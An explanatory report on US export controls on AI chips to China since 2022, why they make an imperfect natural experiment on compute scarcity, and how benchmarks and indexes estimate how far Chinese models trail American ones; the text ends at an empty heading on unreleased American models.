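# Chinese AI labs under US chip export controls: what they show about compute scarcity

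## What did the United States restrict, and when?

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted the sale to China of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips, also called AI accelerators, which companies use to build and run AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department office that writes the country's export rules, has changed the restrictions repeatedly, usually to tighten them and occasionally to loosen them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes their purpose as keeping Chinese companies from the computing power they need for frontier models, the most capable models publicly released at a given date.

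Four years later, Chinese developers are still only months behind. This is surprising because developers have long relied on more computing power, or compute, to improve their models, and most of that compute comes from the restricted chips. Part of the explanation is that, for long stretches, the rules allowed a good deal more than the phrase "chip ban" suggests.

These are the main Chinese companies involved:

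- DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, makes the V3 and R1 models.
- Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, makes Kimi.
- Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, is a spin-off from Tsinghua University and makes the GLM models.
- MiniMax is a Shanghai startup whose models carry its name.
- Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, makes Qwen.
- ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, makes the Doubao chatbot and the models behind it.
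- Tencent, the owner of WeChat, makes Hunyuan.
- Baidu, the search company, makes Ernie.
- Huawei designs the Ascend chips, China's main substitute for those of the American company Nvidia.

Several of them publish open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run on suitable hardware.

### What an AI chip does

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and running it mostly means multiplying them by other numbers. An AI chip is fast because it does many of these multiplications at once.

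Developers train a model by feeding it trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words), measuring how badly it predicts each one, and adjusting its parameters a little. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token and occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months. Serving, or inference, means running the finished model to answer users. It takes only about two operations per parameter per token but continues for as long as people use the model.

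Training and serving depend on different parts of the hardware. In training, a chip processes many tokens together and reuses each number it fetches, so its arithmetic speed matters most. The links between chips also matter, because thousands of chips must constantly exchange results to keep the model synchronized. In serving, the bottleneck is often memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch the model's parameters from the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) stacked beside it. The model generates its answer one token at a time, and the chip must fetch the parameters again for each token.

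A chip running a model with 30 billion one-byte parameters has to fetch 30 gigabytes from memory and do about 60 billion operations to write one token. An Nvidia H100 needs about 9 milliseconds for the fetch and, at its peak speed, 0.03 milliseconds for the arithmetic, so it spends nearly all its time waiting for memory. Operators reduce the waiting per user by answering many users together, so that one fetch serves dozens or hundreds of conversations. If the batch is large enough, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck.

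### Adding up unlike chips

To total a mixed stock of chips, analysts usually convert it into H100-equivalents (H100e). A chip's H100e is its peak 8-bit operations per second divided by those of an H100. The table applies this measure to the six Nvidia chips at the centre of the controls, using Nvidia's published specifications. The A100 and A800 entries are for the versions with 80 gigabytes of memory.

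| Chip | Peak 8-bit operations (trillions per second) | H100e | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Link speed (GB/s) | Sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 624 | 0.32 | 2.0 | 600 | Barred from October 2022 |
| A800 | 624 | 0.32 | 2.0 | 400 | Open until the October 2023 rule |
| H100 | 1,979 | 1.00 | 3.35 | 900 | Barred from October 2022 |
| H800 | 1,979 | 1.00 | 3.35 | 400 | Open until the October 2023 rule |
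| H20 | 296 | 0.15 | 4.0 | 900 | Open until April 2025, then under licence |
| H200 | 1,979 | 1.00 | 4.8 | 900 | Case by case from January 2026 |

The measure's main flaw is that it counts arithmetic speed but not memory speed, so a total in H100e can badly understate how many users a stock of H20s could serve. An H20 has 15% of an H100's arithmetic speed, so 100,000 H20s count as 15,000 H100e. But its memory is about a fifth faster than the H100's. With the 30-billion-parameter model above, it would fetch the parameters in 7.5 milliseconds and write a single answer faster than the H100 does. Arithmetic speed starts to limit the H20 at about 37 simultaneous conversations and the H100 at nearly 300. (Each conversation also has stored context for the chip to fetch, which raises both figures.) An H20 may therefore be worth anything from 0.15 to about 1.2 H100s, depending on the work.

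By contrast, the measure overstates the H800, counting it as a full H100 although its links to other chips run at less than half the speed.

A good serving chip is also useful for training. Developers now teach models to reason partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model generates many attempted solutions and the training rewards the good ones. Generating these attempts is the same kind of work as serving.

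### October 2022 to 2024: chips made to fit the rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security released the first rule on 7 October 2022. It required a licence, which the Bureau would normally refuse, for chips that exceeded thresholds for both arithmetic speed and link speed. The A100 and the H100 exceeded both. Nvidia responded with the A800 and later the H800, which kept the full arithmetic speed but slowed the links to 400 gigabytes per second, below the threshold of 600. For about a year, Chinese companies could lawfully buy chips that matched the A100's arithmetic speed and, from the spring of 2023, the H100's. Companies stockpiled these chips while sales were still legal.

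The Bureau closed this gap in October 2023 with a rule that took effect on 17 November (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*). The rule replaced the test of link speed with one based on "total processing performance" (TPP), a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The main threshold was 4,800, and an H100 scores about 15,800. Lower thresholds applied to chips that pack a lot of performance into a small area. The rule covered both the A800 and the H800.

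Nvidia responded with the H20, which had a score of about 2,370, just under one of the lower thresholds at 2,400. The rule didn't limit memory bandwidth or links between chips, so Nvidia could keep both at full strength while cutting processing power. China could therefore keep buying a good chip for serving models after losing access to good training chips.

The 2023 rule has also included a licence requirement for Chinese-owned firms in other countries since November of that year, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026).

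Separate controls, also from October 2022, cover the machines China would need to make its own advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security added controls on high-bandwidth memory in December 2024, in the rule package that contains *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024).

### 2025: the H20 stopped, then released

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted countries into three tiers of access to American chips (Miller Chevalier, *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update*, 2026). The Trump administration announced on 13 May, two days before the rule was due to take effect, that it would not enforce it. On the same day, it warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break American law (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg,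 *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*).

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell its H20 chip to China, which in practice stopped sales. In July the government promised to grant licences, and in August it began issuing them under an arrangement that would give Washington 15% of the revenue.

By then the Chinese government had become the obstacle. On 31 July China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, and in August officials urged Chinese companies to avoid the chip. From this point on, you can't infer what China received from what the United States allowed.

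### 2026: the H200 approved and mostly undelivered

President Trump said in December 2025 that he would allow sales of the H200, a chip with the same computing power as the H100 and 43% faster memory. On 15 January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) formally moved such chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The rule covers chips already on sale in the United States that have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is under both limits, as is the H100, which had been barred for more than three years. Nvidia's newer B200 exceeds the TPP limit, at about 36,000.

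Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States, and exporters must certify that the exports will not delay any American order. An American laboratory must test samples before the chips leave the country. Nvidia's H200 is made in Taiwan, so it must first be imported into the United States, which incurs a new 25% tariff.

The US Commerce Department approved the sale of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies from December 2025 through May 2026, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee figures in AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). The total included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba.

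H200 deliveries to China were still negligible in July, according to Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that Beijing let the first H200s through to ByteDance and Tencent in August, but most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. By November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's permission, and several large internet companies had received around 10,000 each, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The same article reports that Nvidia had ended the shipments after sales of $2.4 billion in one quarter, and that its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, gave no reason.

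Hong Kong may be a convenient place to hold chips before they enter mainland China. American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so a licence for China also covers chips sent there.

### Chips abroad: owned and rented

The January rule kept the presumption of denial for Chinese-owned firms outside China. A company such as Alibaba could hope for a licence for a data centre in Hangzhou but expect a refusal for one in Malaysia. Exporters were unsure whether the restriction outside China still applied, because the AI Diffusion Rule had moved the 2023 requirement to a different section of the regulations and the Bureau had since promised not to enforce that rule. On 31 May 2026, the Bureau issued guidance that the 2023 requirement had applied all along (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026, *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*). The Bureau added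 that bona fide data-centre operators did not have to switch anything off for the time being.

For years, American law did not restrict remote access, which means using chips in a data centre abroad over the network without importing them. The Bureau concluded in a 2009 advisory opinion, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud fell outside its regulations, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese developer barred from buying an H100 could therefore rent thousands of them from a foreign operator. Members of Congress had called this a loophole for some time, and the House had passed a bill to close it, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

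In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closed much of the remote-access loophole. The rule attaches a condition to the chips rather than redefining renting as an export. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers the chips needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides a "significant" volume of compute to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. This applies wherever the data centre is located. An operator who takes on such a customer after buying the chips also needs a licence.

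According to Morrison Foerster, "significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, and data centres that work as one linked system count together. At the H100's TPP score, that is about 760 H100s, well below the thousands of chips used in a frontier training run. The Bureau reviews applications case by case, so the rule is not a flat ban. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that select products for shoppers or posts for social-media users, are exempt, which should benefit ByteDance. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk of diversion. Chips for companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are excepted, provided that whoever exports or transfers the chips reports it. The rule also formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule.

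The rule became available for inspection on 16 November and took effect on publication, on 19 November. Press reports described the timing differently. An Associated Press report carried by ABC News on 16 November said the rule had taken effect immediately, while Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, wrote that companies with pending or ongoing chip sales had 90 days to obtain licences. Under the text of the rule, the 90 days apply only to data centres that were already supplying significant compute to Chinese-owned companies. These data centres must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027 or "face future export restrictions". Even the newest Chinese models on the market in early December 2026 were therefore almost entirely developed before the rule could affect them.

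## Why is this an imperfect natural experiment?

A natural experiment is an event outside researchers' control that changes conditions for one group and not another, or for one more than another. *Using natural experiments to evaluate population health and health system interventions* (Craig, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Scotland, which set a minimum price for alcohol in 2018 while England did not. Researchers compared alcohol-related deaths in the two countries before and after the change. Nobody assigned the policy at random, but England was similar enough to suggest what would have happened in Scotland without it.

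The chip controls look like a natural experiment because Washington cut one country's access to compute and left its own companies alone. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. That gap alone does not show that the controls set China back seven months, or that compute matters less than people thought.

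The effect of the controls depends on how far behind the United States China would have been without them, which the seven-month gap doesn't show. If Chinese labs would otherwise have caught up, the controls set them back about seven months. If they would have been a year behind anyway, the controls must have helped them.

The Chinese case does not fully meet any of the four conditions for an ideal version of this experiment: a sharp cut in compute on a known date, a similar group of developers who kept their chips, a good record of both groups from before the cut, and no chips or knowledge passing between them.

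An older US export rule came much closer to a natural experiment. In June 2007 the United States restricted exports to China of certain civilian goods with military uses. The draft listed 77 product categories, and officials dropped 18 from the final version. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used data from 2001 to 2013 to compare Chinese firms that had imported the restricted products with firms that had imported only the dropped ones. Relative to the comparison firms, the affected firms' imports of controlled goods fell by 89.5% from the United States and by 55.4% overall. Their research spending rose by 49.1% and their patent applications by 41.3%.

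Officials considered military usefulness and whether China could buy the goods elsewhere when they chose the 18 products, so the choice was not random. But both sets of firms were in the same country, and the researchers could check their histories. The AI chip rule, however, covers all of China, so it left no exempt Chinese labs for comparison.

### Almost no record from before

OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks after the first chip rule, and most of the race to build such models came afterwards. Epoch AI's comparison starts in 2023, when the controls were already in force.

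Researchers usually compare unlike groups by measuring how the gap between them changes, a method called difference-in-differences. Here, that requires knowing the gap before the controls. Suppose Chinese models were seven months behind afterwards. If they were three months behind before, the gap widened by four months, which would suggest that the controls set Chinese labs back. If they were 12 months behind before, the gap narrowed by five months, which would support the opposite conclusion.

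A few older models give a rough idea of how far China trailed the US before the controls. Tsinghua University's GLM-130B, from August 2022, was roughly as good as GPT-3, which OpenAI had introduced in 2020. That would put China about two years behind. But this is a weak baseline, because few companies anywhere were investing heavily in language models at the time.

October 2022 is also a doubtful starting date. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) traces the present phase of controls to 2018, when Washington began pressing the Netherlands to keep SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, from getting its most advanced lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. Without that pressure, SMIC would have received its first machine in 2019 and, the article argues, would probably have become the world's second-largest producer of advanced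 AI chips, after Taiwan's TSMC. If so, a comparison that starts in 2022 leaves out what may be one of the largest effects of American policy, because by then China had already lost the chips it would have made itself.

### A partial cut that companies saw coming

For much of the time, Chinese companies could still buy chips made to fit the rules, so they never went from full access to none on a single day. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, calculate that the January 2026 rule, which opened the way for H200 exports to China, shrank the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. But Beijing kept most of the H200s out of the mainland, so Chinese labs benefited little from the change.

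Companies also prepared for the controls by buying chips early, which delayed the shortage until after the rules took effect. Chinese labs kept using their H800s after October 2023, so comparing models trained just before and just after that date would show little difference even if the chips were essential. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, list this delay among the main obstacles to measuring the effects of export controls, since the consequences may appear gradually as firms use up their inventories.

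China's own policy also makes the experiment harder to interpret. *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes national and provincial programmes to replace foreign chips with Chinese ones. A lab that lacks Nvidia chips in late 2026 may lack them because Washington refused a licence or because Beijing discouraged the purchase. These causes are hard to separate, since CSIS also finds that the American controls made Beijing's campaign more urgent.

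### Knowledge and chips cross the line

In a good experiment, what happens to one group does not affect the other. *Conceptualising natural and quasi experiments in public health* advises researchers to choose control groups that are independent and free of such spillovers. AI developers are not independent in this way, because they read each other's papers, build on each other's open-weight models and sometimes train on the outputs of a rival's model (distillation).

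Researchers also move between countries. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites research showing that 47% of top AI researchers in 2022 had done their undergraduate studies in China. It also points to the March 2023 leak of Meta's LLaMA model, which gave developers everywhere a base for their own models. Knowledge also flows from China to the US, since American developers use Qwen and DeepSeek models.

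A lab that follows a leader can skip many of the failed experiments that used up the leader's compute. China's small lag therefore shows, at most, how well a follower can do with fewer chips while someone else is ahead. If every lab had lost the same share of its compute, there would have been no leader to learn from, and progress might have slowed far more.

The controls may also have given American labs more chips. When Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, a chip that it cannot ship to China is available to an American customer. The Bureau requires that sales to China not delay American orders, which suggests that it also sees buyers in the two countries as competing for chips. Some of the gap between the two countries could therefore come from American labs speeding up.

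### The rules as written and the compute actually lost

When some patients in a medical trial don't take their assigned drug, researchers distinguish the effect of prescribing the drug from the effect of taking it. Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure by 10 points in anyone who takes it, but only 40% of the patients assigned to it do. The group's average then falls by only 4 points, which is the effect of prescribing the drug but understates the effect of taking it.

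Herbert, Kasza and Bø (2018), in *Analysis of randomised trials with long-term follow-up*, explain how to get from one answer to the other. The difference between the groups as assigned is the "intention to treat" effect. Dividing it by the difference in the shares of each group that received the treatment gives the effect on patients who comply with their assignment:

effect of taking the drug = 4 points ÷ (0.40 − 0) = 10 points

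Suppose that 10% of the placebo group also get the drug. Their average falls by 1 point, and the difference between the groups shrinks to 3. Dividing this by 0.40 − 0.10 again gives 10. *A framework for the design, conduct and interpretation of randomised controlled trials* calls this second problem contamination and says it dilutes the estimated effect because the groups' experiences become more alike.

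The treatment in this natural experiment is a loss of compute, which the export controls only partly imposed on Chinese companies that bought H800s, smuggled H100s or rented chips in Malaysia. The effect of the controls, evasion included, is therefore the right estimate for judging the policy, but finding out how much compute matters to AI progress requires a separate estimate, based on the compute that companies actually lost.

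Suppose, using invented numbers, that the rules as written would take away 80% of a lab's compute, but workarounds limit the loss to 20%, and the lab falls two months behind as a result. The 20% loss caused the delay, so comparing the two months with the 80% would understate how much compute matters. Model capability tends to rise with each multiplication of compute, so it makes sense to compare the two losses as factors. A 20% loss divides the lab's compute by 1.25, and an 80% loss divides it by 5, which is the same as dividing by 1.25 about seven times. If each such division delays the lab by two months, the full loss would delay it by about 14.

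Real data can't be corrected so neatly, partly because nobody outside the companies knows how much compute they lost. Liu and colleagues could measure the fall in imports from customs records, but those records omit smuggled chips. The database behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covers only about 10% to 20% of China's total computing performance. The paper suggests that the controls may have made Chinese supercomputer owners more secretive, especially about smuggled chips, although it finds that this had little effect on the database's coverage.

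The division also rests on assumptions that hold in many drug trials but probably fail here. One is that assignment affects the outcome only through the treatment. The controls may have brought more state support even to Chinese labs that lost few chips, or pushed those labs to work harder on efficiency. The firms in the 2007 case did increase their research when they lost access to American goods.

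There must also be no "defiers", who in a drug trial are people who take the drug only if assigned not to. An AI Frontiers article raises the possibility that some state-owned Chinese companies bought AI chips they did not need because the controls convinced Beijing that the chips were important. Those companies would be defiers because the ban led them to buy more chips, but the article calls the evidence for this weak.

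A simple comparison of Chinese companies that found ways round the rules with those that did not could overstate the benefit of extra chips. A company that manages to rent thousands of chips abroad is probably richer and better connected than one that can't, and might have built better models anyway. Herbert and colleagues warn against a similar comparison in medicine. In their example, depressed patients are less likely to keep up an exercise programme and also report more pain, so comparing patients who exercised with those who did not would make exercise look more effective than it is.

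### American labs or Mistral?

The natural comparison is with American labs, but they differ from Chinese labs in more than their access to chips. They had a head start with large language models, and the biggest can spend more, so some of the gap may be due to money. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, blamed the ban on advanced chips instead, saying in a 2024 interview that AI Frontiers quotes, "Money has never been the problem for us". But DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, so its finances are weak evidence about those of other Chinese startups.

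One remedy, which *Conceptualising natural and quasi experiments in public health* recommends, is to use several control groups that differ from each other in some important way. Developers in other rich countries are natural candidates because they can buy American chips freely. (Washington never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule, which might have changed that.)

Mistral, a French startup, is probably the best placed of these developers. In October 2026 it introduced Large 4, its most capable model so far, which has a trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active at a time. The company called it competitive with the strongest open models in the world. *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026) reports a narrower claim, that it is the best open model built in the West.

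Independent tests fit the narrower version. *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (Downing, 2026) reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Large 4 a score of 38, the best for any model from outside the United States and China but below open models from Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek. On that basis, *Avec son nouveau modèle, Mistral place la France au troisième rang mondial* (Saillofest, 2026) ranks France third in the world. Mistral had been further from the top earlier in the year. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) shows that all six companies in the top tier of Arena, a ranking based on human votes, were American or Chinese as of March.

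The French developer has free access to chips but is behind several Chinese developers that lack it. This is probably because the right to buy chips is of little use without the money to buy them in bulk and the people to use them well, and China has more of both than France does. That explanation is more plausible than the idea that export controls improve a country's AI models. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the commentator scaling01, argues instead that Europe has the money and the talent but has shown no real interest in competing. Under either explanation, France and China differ in something other than legal access to chips.

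This makes China's small lag weaker evidence that the controls did little. Whatever put Chinese labs ahead of Mistral would also have helped them without the controls, and they might then have matched or overtaken the American labs. But Mistral is a single company, and we can't use it to judge how much compute itself matters without knowing how many chips it used.

### What causal studies have measured

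Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, come closest to applying these methods to the controls and Chinese AI. They counted how often developers on the code-sharing site GitHub copied software projects in the weeks around four American policy events: the CHIPS Act of August 2022 and the export rules of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. For projects related to language models, weekly copying rose by 0.143 copies per project among developers they classed as Chinese and by 0.012 among those they classed as American. Jin and colleagues also compared these changes with those for other software projects, to account for a general rise in activity.

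The classification is crude because it counts any copying up to hour 17 of the day as Chinese and anything later as American. GitHub records events in Universal Time, so this rule probably counts a whole working day in Paris, and the morning in New York, as Chinese. Copying code is also very different from building a frontier model. The result fits the idea that the controls drew Chinese developers towards open models, but it doesn't show whether their best models got better or worse.

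Albertson and colleagues studied the Entity List, an American register of foreign companies that need a licence to receive most American goods. Because the list names individual companies, they could compare listed Chinese firms with unlisted ones. Listing reduced revenue by 58%, employment by 33% and total assets by 36%. The firms in the 2007 study, by contrast, increased their research after losing American goods. A company can shrink and still do more research, so the apparent effect of a control depends heavily on what researchers measure.

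CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* doesn't show how well Chinese labs coped with the controls, because it looked at 30 semiconductor companies in the United States and allied countries, which are the sellers rather than the Chinese buyers. Abiri mistakenly cites it to argue that export controls have limited effect. The companies affected by the October 2022 rule raised research spending by 68%, against 27% for the others. CSIS suggests that this happened because the rule targeted AI chips just as the market for them was booming.

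### Which way the biases run

The table shows how each rival explanation would distort an estimate based only on how far Chinese models now lag behind American ones. The effect of the controls and the effect of lost compute need separate columns. Smuggling, for instance, doesn't distort an estimate of the controls' effect, because it is part of how they worked in practice. But it makes lost compute look less harmful than it is, because companies lost less than the rules imply.

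| Rival explanation | Estimated effect of the controls | Estimated effect of lost compute |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies stockpiled, smuggled or rented chips | No bias once stockpiles run down | Too small |
| Chinese labs learned from American models and papers | No bias while American labs lead | Too small |
| The controls prompted extra effort or state support | No bias | Too small |
| China has more talent and money than most countries | Too small | Too small |
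| American labs had more money and a head start | Too large | Too large |
| American labs got chips that China could not buy | Too large | Too large |
| Beijing turned chips away | Too large | No bias |

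## How far behind are Chinese models?

Testers estimate how many months a Chinese model lags by finding out when American models first reached its score. If a Chinese model released in April 2026 performs about as well as an American one from August 2025, it is eight months behind.

Few tests last long enough to compare models released years apart. Benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks used to compare models, tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. By then the best models solve nearly every task, so their scores no longer show which is better. Scores from 2023 and 2026 therefore usually come from different tests.

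The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks into one scale. As scaling01 explains, Epoch estimates how hard each benchmark is and how sharply its scores rise with ability, then finds the ability level that best fits each model's results. The models don't all need to have taken the same tests. The original GPT-4 (March 2023) scores about 126, and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150.

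Epoch AI measures the lag for each day since 2023 by taking the best Chinese model then available and finding the last date on which the leading American model was no better. It treats scores within one point of each other as equal. The lag averages seven months and ranges from four to 14. The longest lag ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model passed GPT-4. When the data end, in December 2025, no Chinese model had passed o3, which OpenAI released that April.

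The size of the lag depends a good deal on how you count it. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6 in Epoch AI's data. GPT-5 was nearly that good in August 2025, so you could call K2.6 eight months behind. But no American model beat K2.6's score until Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scores 153.5, on 18 November 2025. Under Epoch's rule, the lag is therefore five months. Scores rise in jumps as new models are released, so the data can't show which figure is closer to the truth.

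Epoch's most recent estimate, from May 2026, compares open-weight models with closed ones rather than Chinese models with American ones. The two comparisons are nearly the same, because the leading open-weight models at the time, such as Kimi K2.5 and K2.6, were Chinese. From January to late May, open models were four months behind on average. Epoch used a more lenient rule than it had for its earlier estimate of seven months, so the lower figure doesn't show that the lag shrank. The new rule allowed for uncertainty in the scores and counted an open model as level with an older closed model unless the closed model was significantly better. When Epoch instead required the open model's central estimate to be higher, the lag was six months.

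### How CAISI measures ability

The US government estimates the gap through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also houses the bureau that writes the export rules, so it is not disinterested. But it publishes its method, and it committed to a set of tests before it knew how DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, would do on them (CAISI, 2026).

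The method comes from item response theory, which psychologists use to estimate each student's ability and each question's difficulty from exam results. Here the models are the students and the benchmark tasks are the questions.

CAISI first ran V4 on nine benchmarks in five fields: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It gave the models comparable token budgets and software for using tools. It then pooled the results with those of other models, for a total of 16 benchmarks and 35 models.

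CAISI assumes that a model with ability θ, attempting a task of difficulty δ, succeeds with probability

p = σ(θ − δ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model succeeds half the time on a task whose difficulty equals its ability. Rearranging the formula gives the odds of success, p / (1 − p), as e^(θ − δ), so a stronger model's odds are better by the same factor on every task.

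CAISI then estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit the record of successes and failures. It gives each field equal weight, and each benchmark equal weight within its field, so three mathematics contests together count as much as one set of abstract puzzles.

CAISI scores models' abilities and plots the scores against release dates. V4 scored 800, give or take 28, level with GPT-5, which was released about eight months earlier. Trend lines through each country's best models are also roughly eight months apart.

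GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, scored 1260. CAISI's May evaluation states that every 200 points triple the odds of success, so V4's deficit of 460 points is worth a factor of

3^(460/200) = 3^2.3 ≈ 12.5

The tripling is rounded. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the scale as a tenfold increase in the odds of success per 400 points, which makes GPT-5.5's odds about 14 times V4's. On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5's odds are therefore about 14 to 1, so it should succeed about 93% of the time.

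The eight-month gap is an average over fields in which V4 was nearly level with the frontier and others in which it was far behind. V4 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics contests and on one of the two science benchmarks, but its overall score is 199 points lower because it did much worse on hacking, abstract puzzles and rewriting software.

### Why verdicts differ so much

DeepSeek's own tests put V4 about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which would make it two months behind. Stanford's AI Index 2026 gives the gap between the US and China as 2.7 percentage points. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports that it was about 3% by October, the lowest on record.

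CAISI's results for V4 and GPT-5.5 show how the choice of tests can produce almost any of these verdicts.

| Benchmark | Content | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 32% (estimated from a partial run) | 71% | 39 |
| PortBench | Rewriting software in another language | 44% | 78% | 34 |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | Abstract puzzles | 46% | 79% | 33 |
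| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 74% | 81% | 7 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 90% | 96% | 6 |
| FrontierScience | Expert-level science problems | 74% | 79% | 5 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | School mathematics contest | 97% | 100% | 3 |
| SMT 2025 | School mathematics contest | 96% | 99% | 3 |
| PUMaC 2024 | School mathematics contest | 96% | 96% | 0 |

GPT-5.5 leads by an average of 35 points on the first three benchmarks and four points on the other six. Using only those six would give a gap almost as small as Stanford's.

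#### Saturated tests

The mathematics contests can no longer show which model is ahead, because both get nearly everything right. Under CAISI's formula, the same difference in ability produces a smaller gap in percentage points when both scores are close to 100%. With a 14-fold advantage in odds, GPT-5.5 should solve 61% of the tasks that V4 solves 10% of the time, a gap of 51 points. On tasks that V4 solves 90% of the time, GPT-5.5 should score 99%, a gap of nine points.

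As both countries' models approach 100% on a test, the gap between their scores must shrink, even if neither country is gaining on the other. The falling percentages are therefore not good evidence that Chinese models are catching up. Artificial Analysis, a testing firm with one of the most widely quoted indexes, dropped GPQA-Diamond in September 2026 because models had saturated it.

#### Held-out tests

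In a held-out test, the testers keep the questions or answers private. Public questions can end up in a model's training data, and developers can tune a model to do well on them. V4 is far behind on both PortBench, which is private, and the ARC-AGI-2 set, which only a few outsiders may have seen.

GLM-5.2 shows the same pattern. Z.ai rated its ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and it came within six points of GPT-5.5 on the public SWE-Bench Verified benchmark. But it scored 42% on PortBench, against 78% for GPT-5.5, and CAISI rated it significantly below even the older Opus 4.6.

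V4's largest gap in the table is on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public, so secrecy can't be the whole explanation. The three benchmarks with wide gaps are also the hardest, so V4 may be struggling as much with difficulty as with unfamiliar questions.

Kimi K3 is a clear exception to the pattern. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that the model scored 1543 on AA-Briefcase, a fully private set of office tasks that involve thousands of files and produce a spreadsheet, presentation or similar output. That put it just behind Claude Fable 5 (1574) and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (1501). Moonshot could not have trained on those tasks, so at least some of K3's ability in this kind of work is real.

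#### Benchmark selection

When Moonshot launched K3 in July, it published results on 35 benchmarks. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. But scaling01 points out that 24 of the 35 tested vision or agentic work (using tools over many steps), and that none tested cybersecurity, long documents or serious mathematics. In Epoch's early results on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older.

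Chinese and American developers alike have an incentive to publish the tests on which their models do well. Independent indexes also involve choices. The commentator objects that 58% of the July version of the Artificial Analysis index came from agent tasks and short coding problems, with weights that the firm chose by hand. He puts K3 between 1.2 and 1.6 months behind on that index and between 4.4 and 5.3 months behind on a preliminary estimate of its Epoch score. Since both figures are for the same model, the whole difference comes from what the two indexes measure.

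#### Unreleased American models

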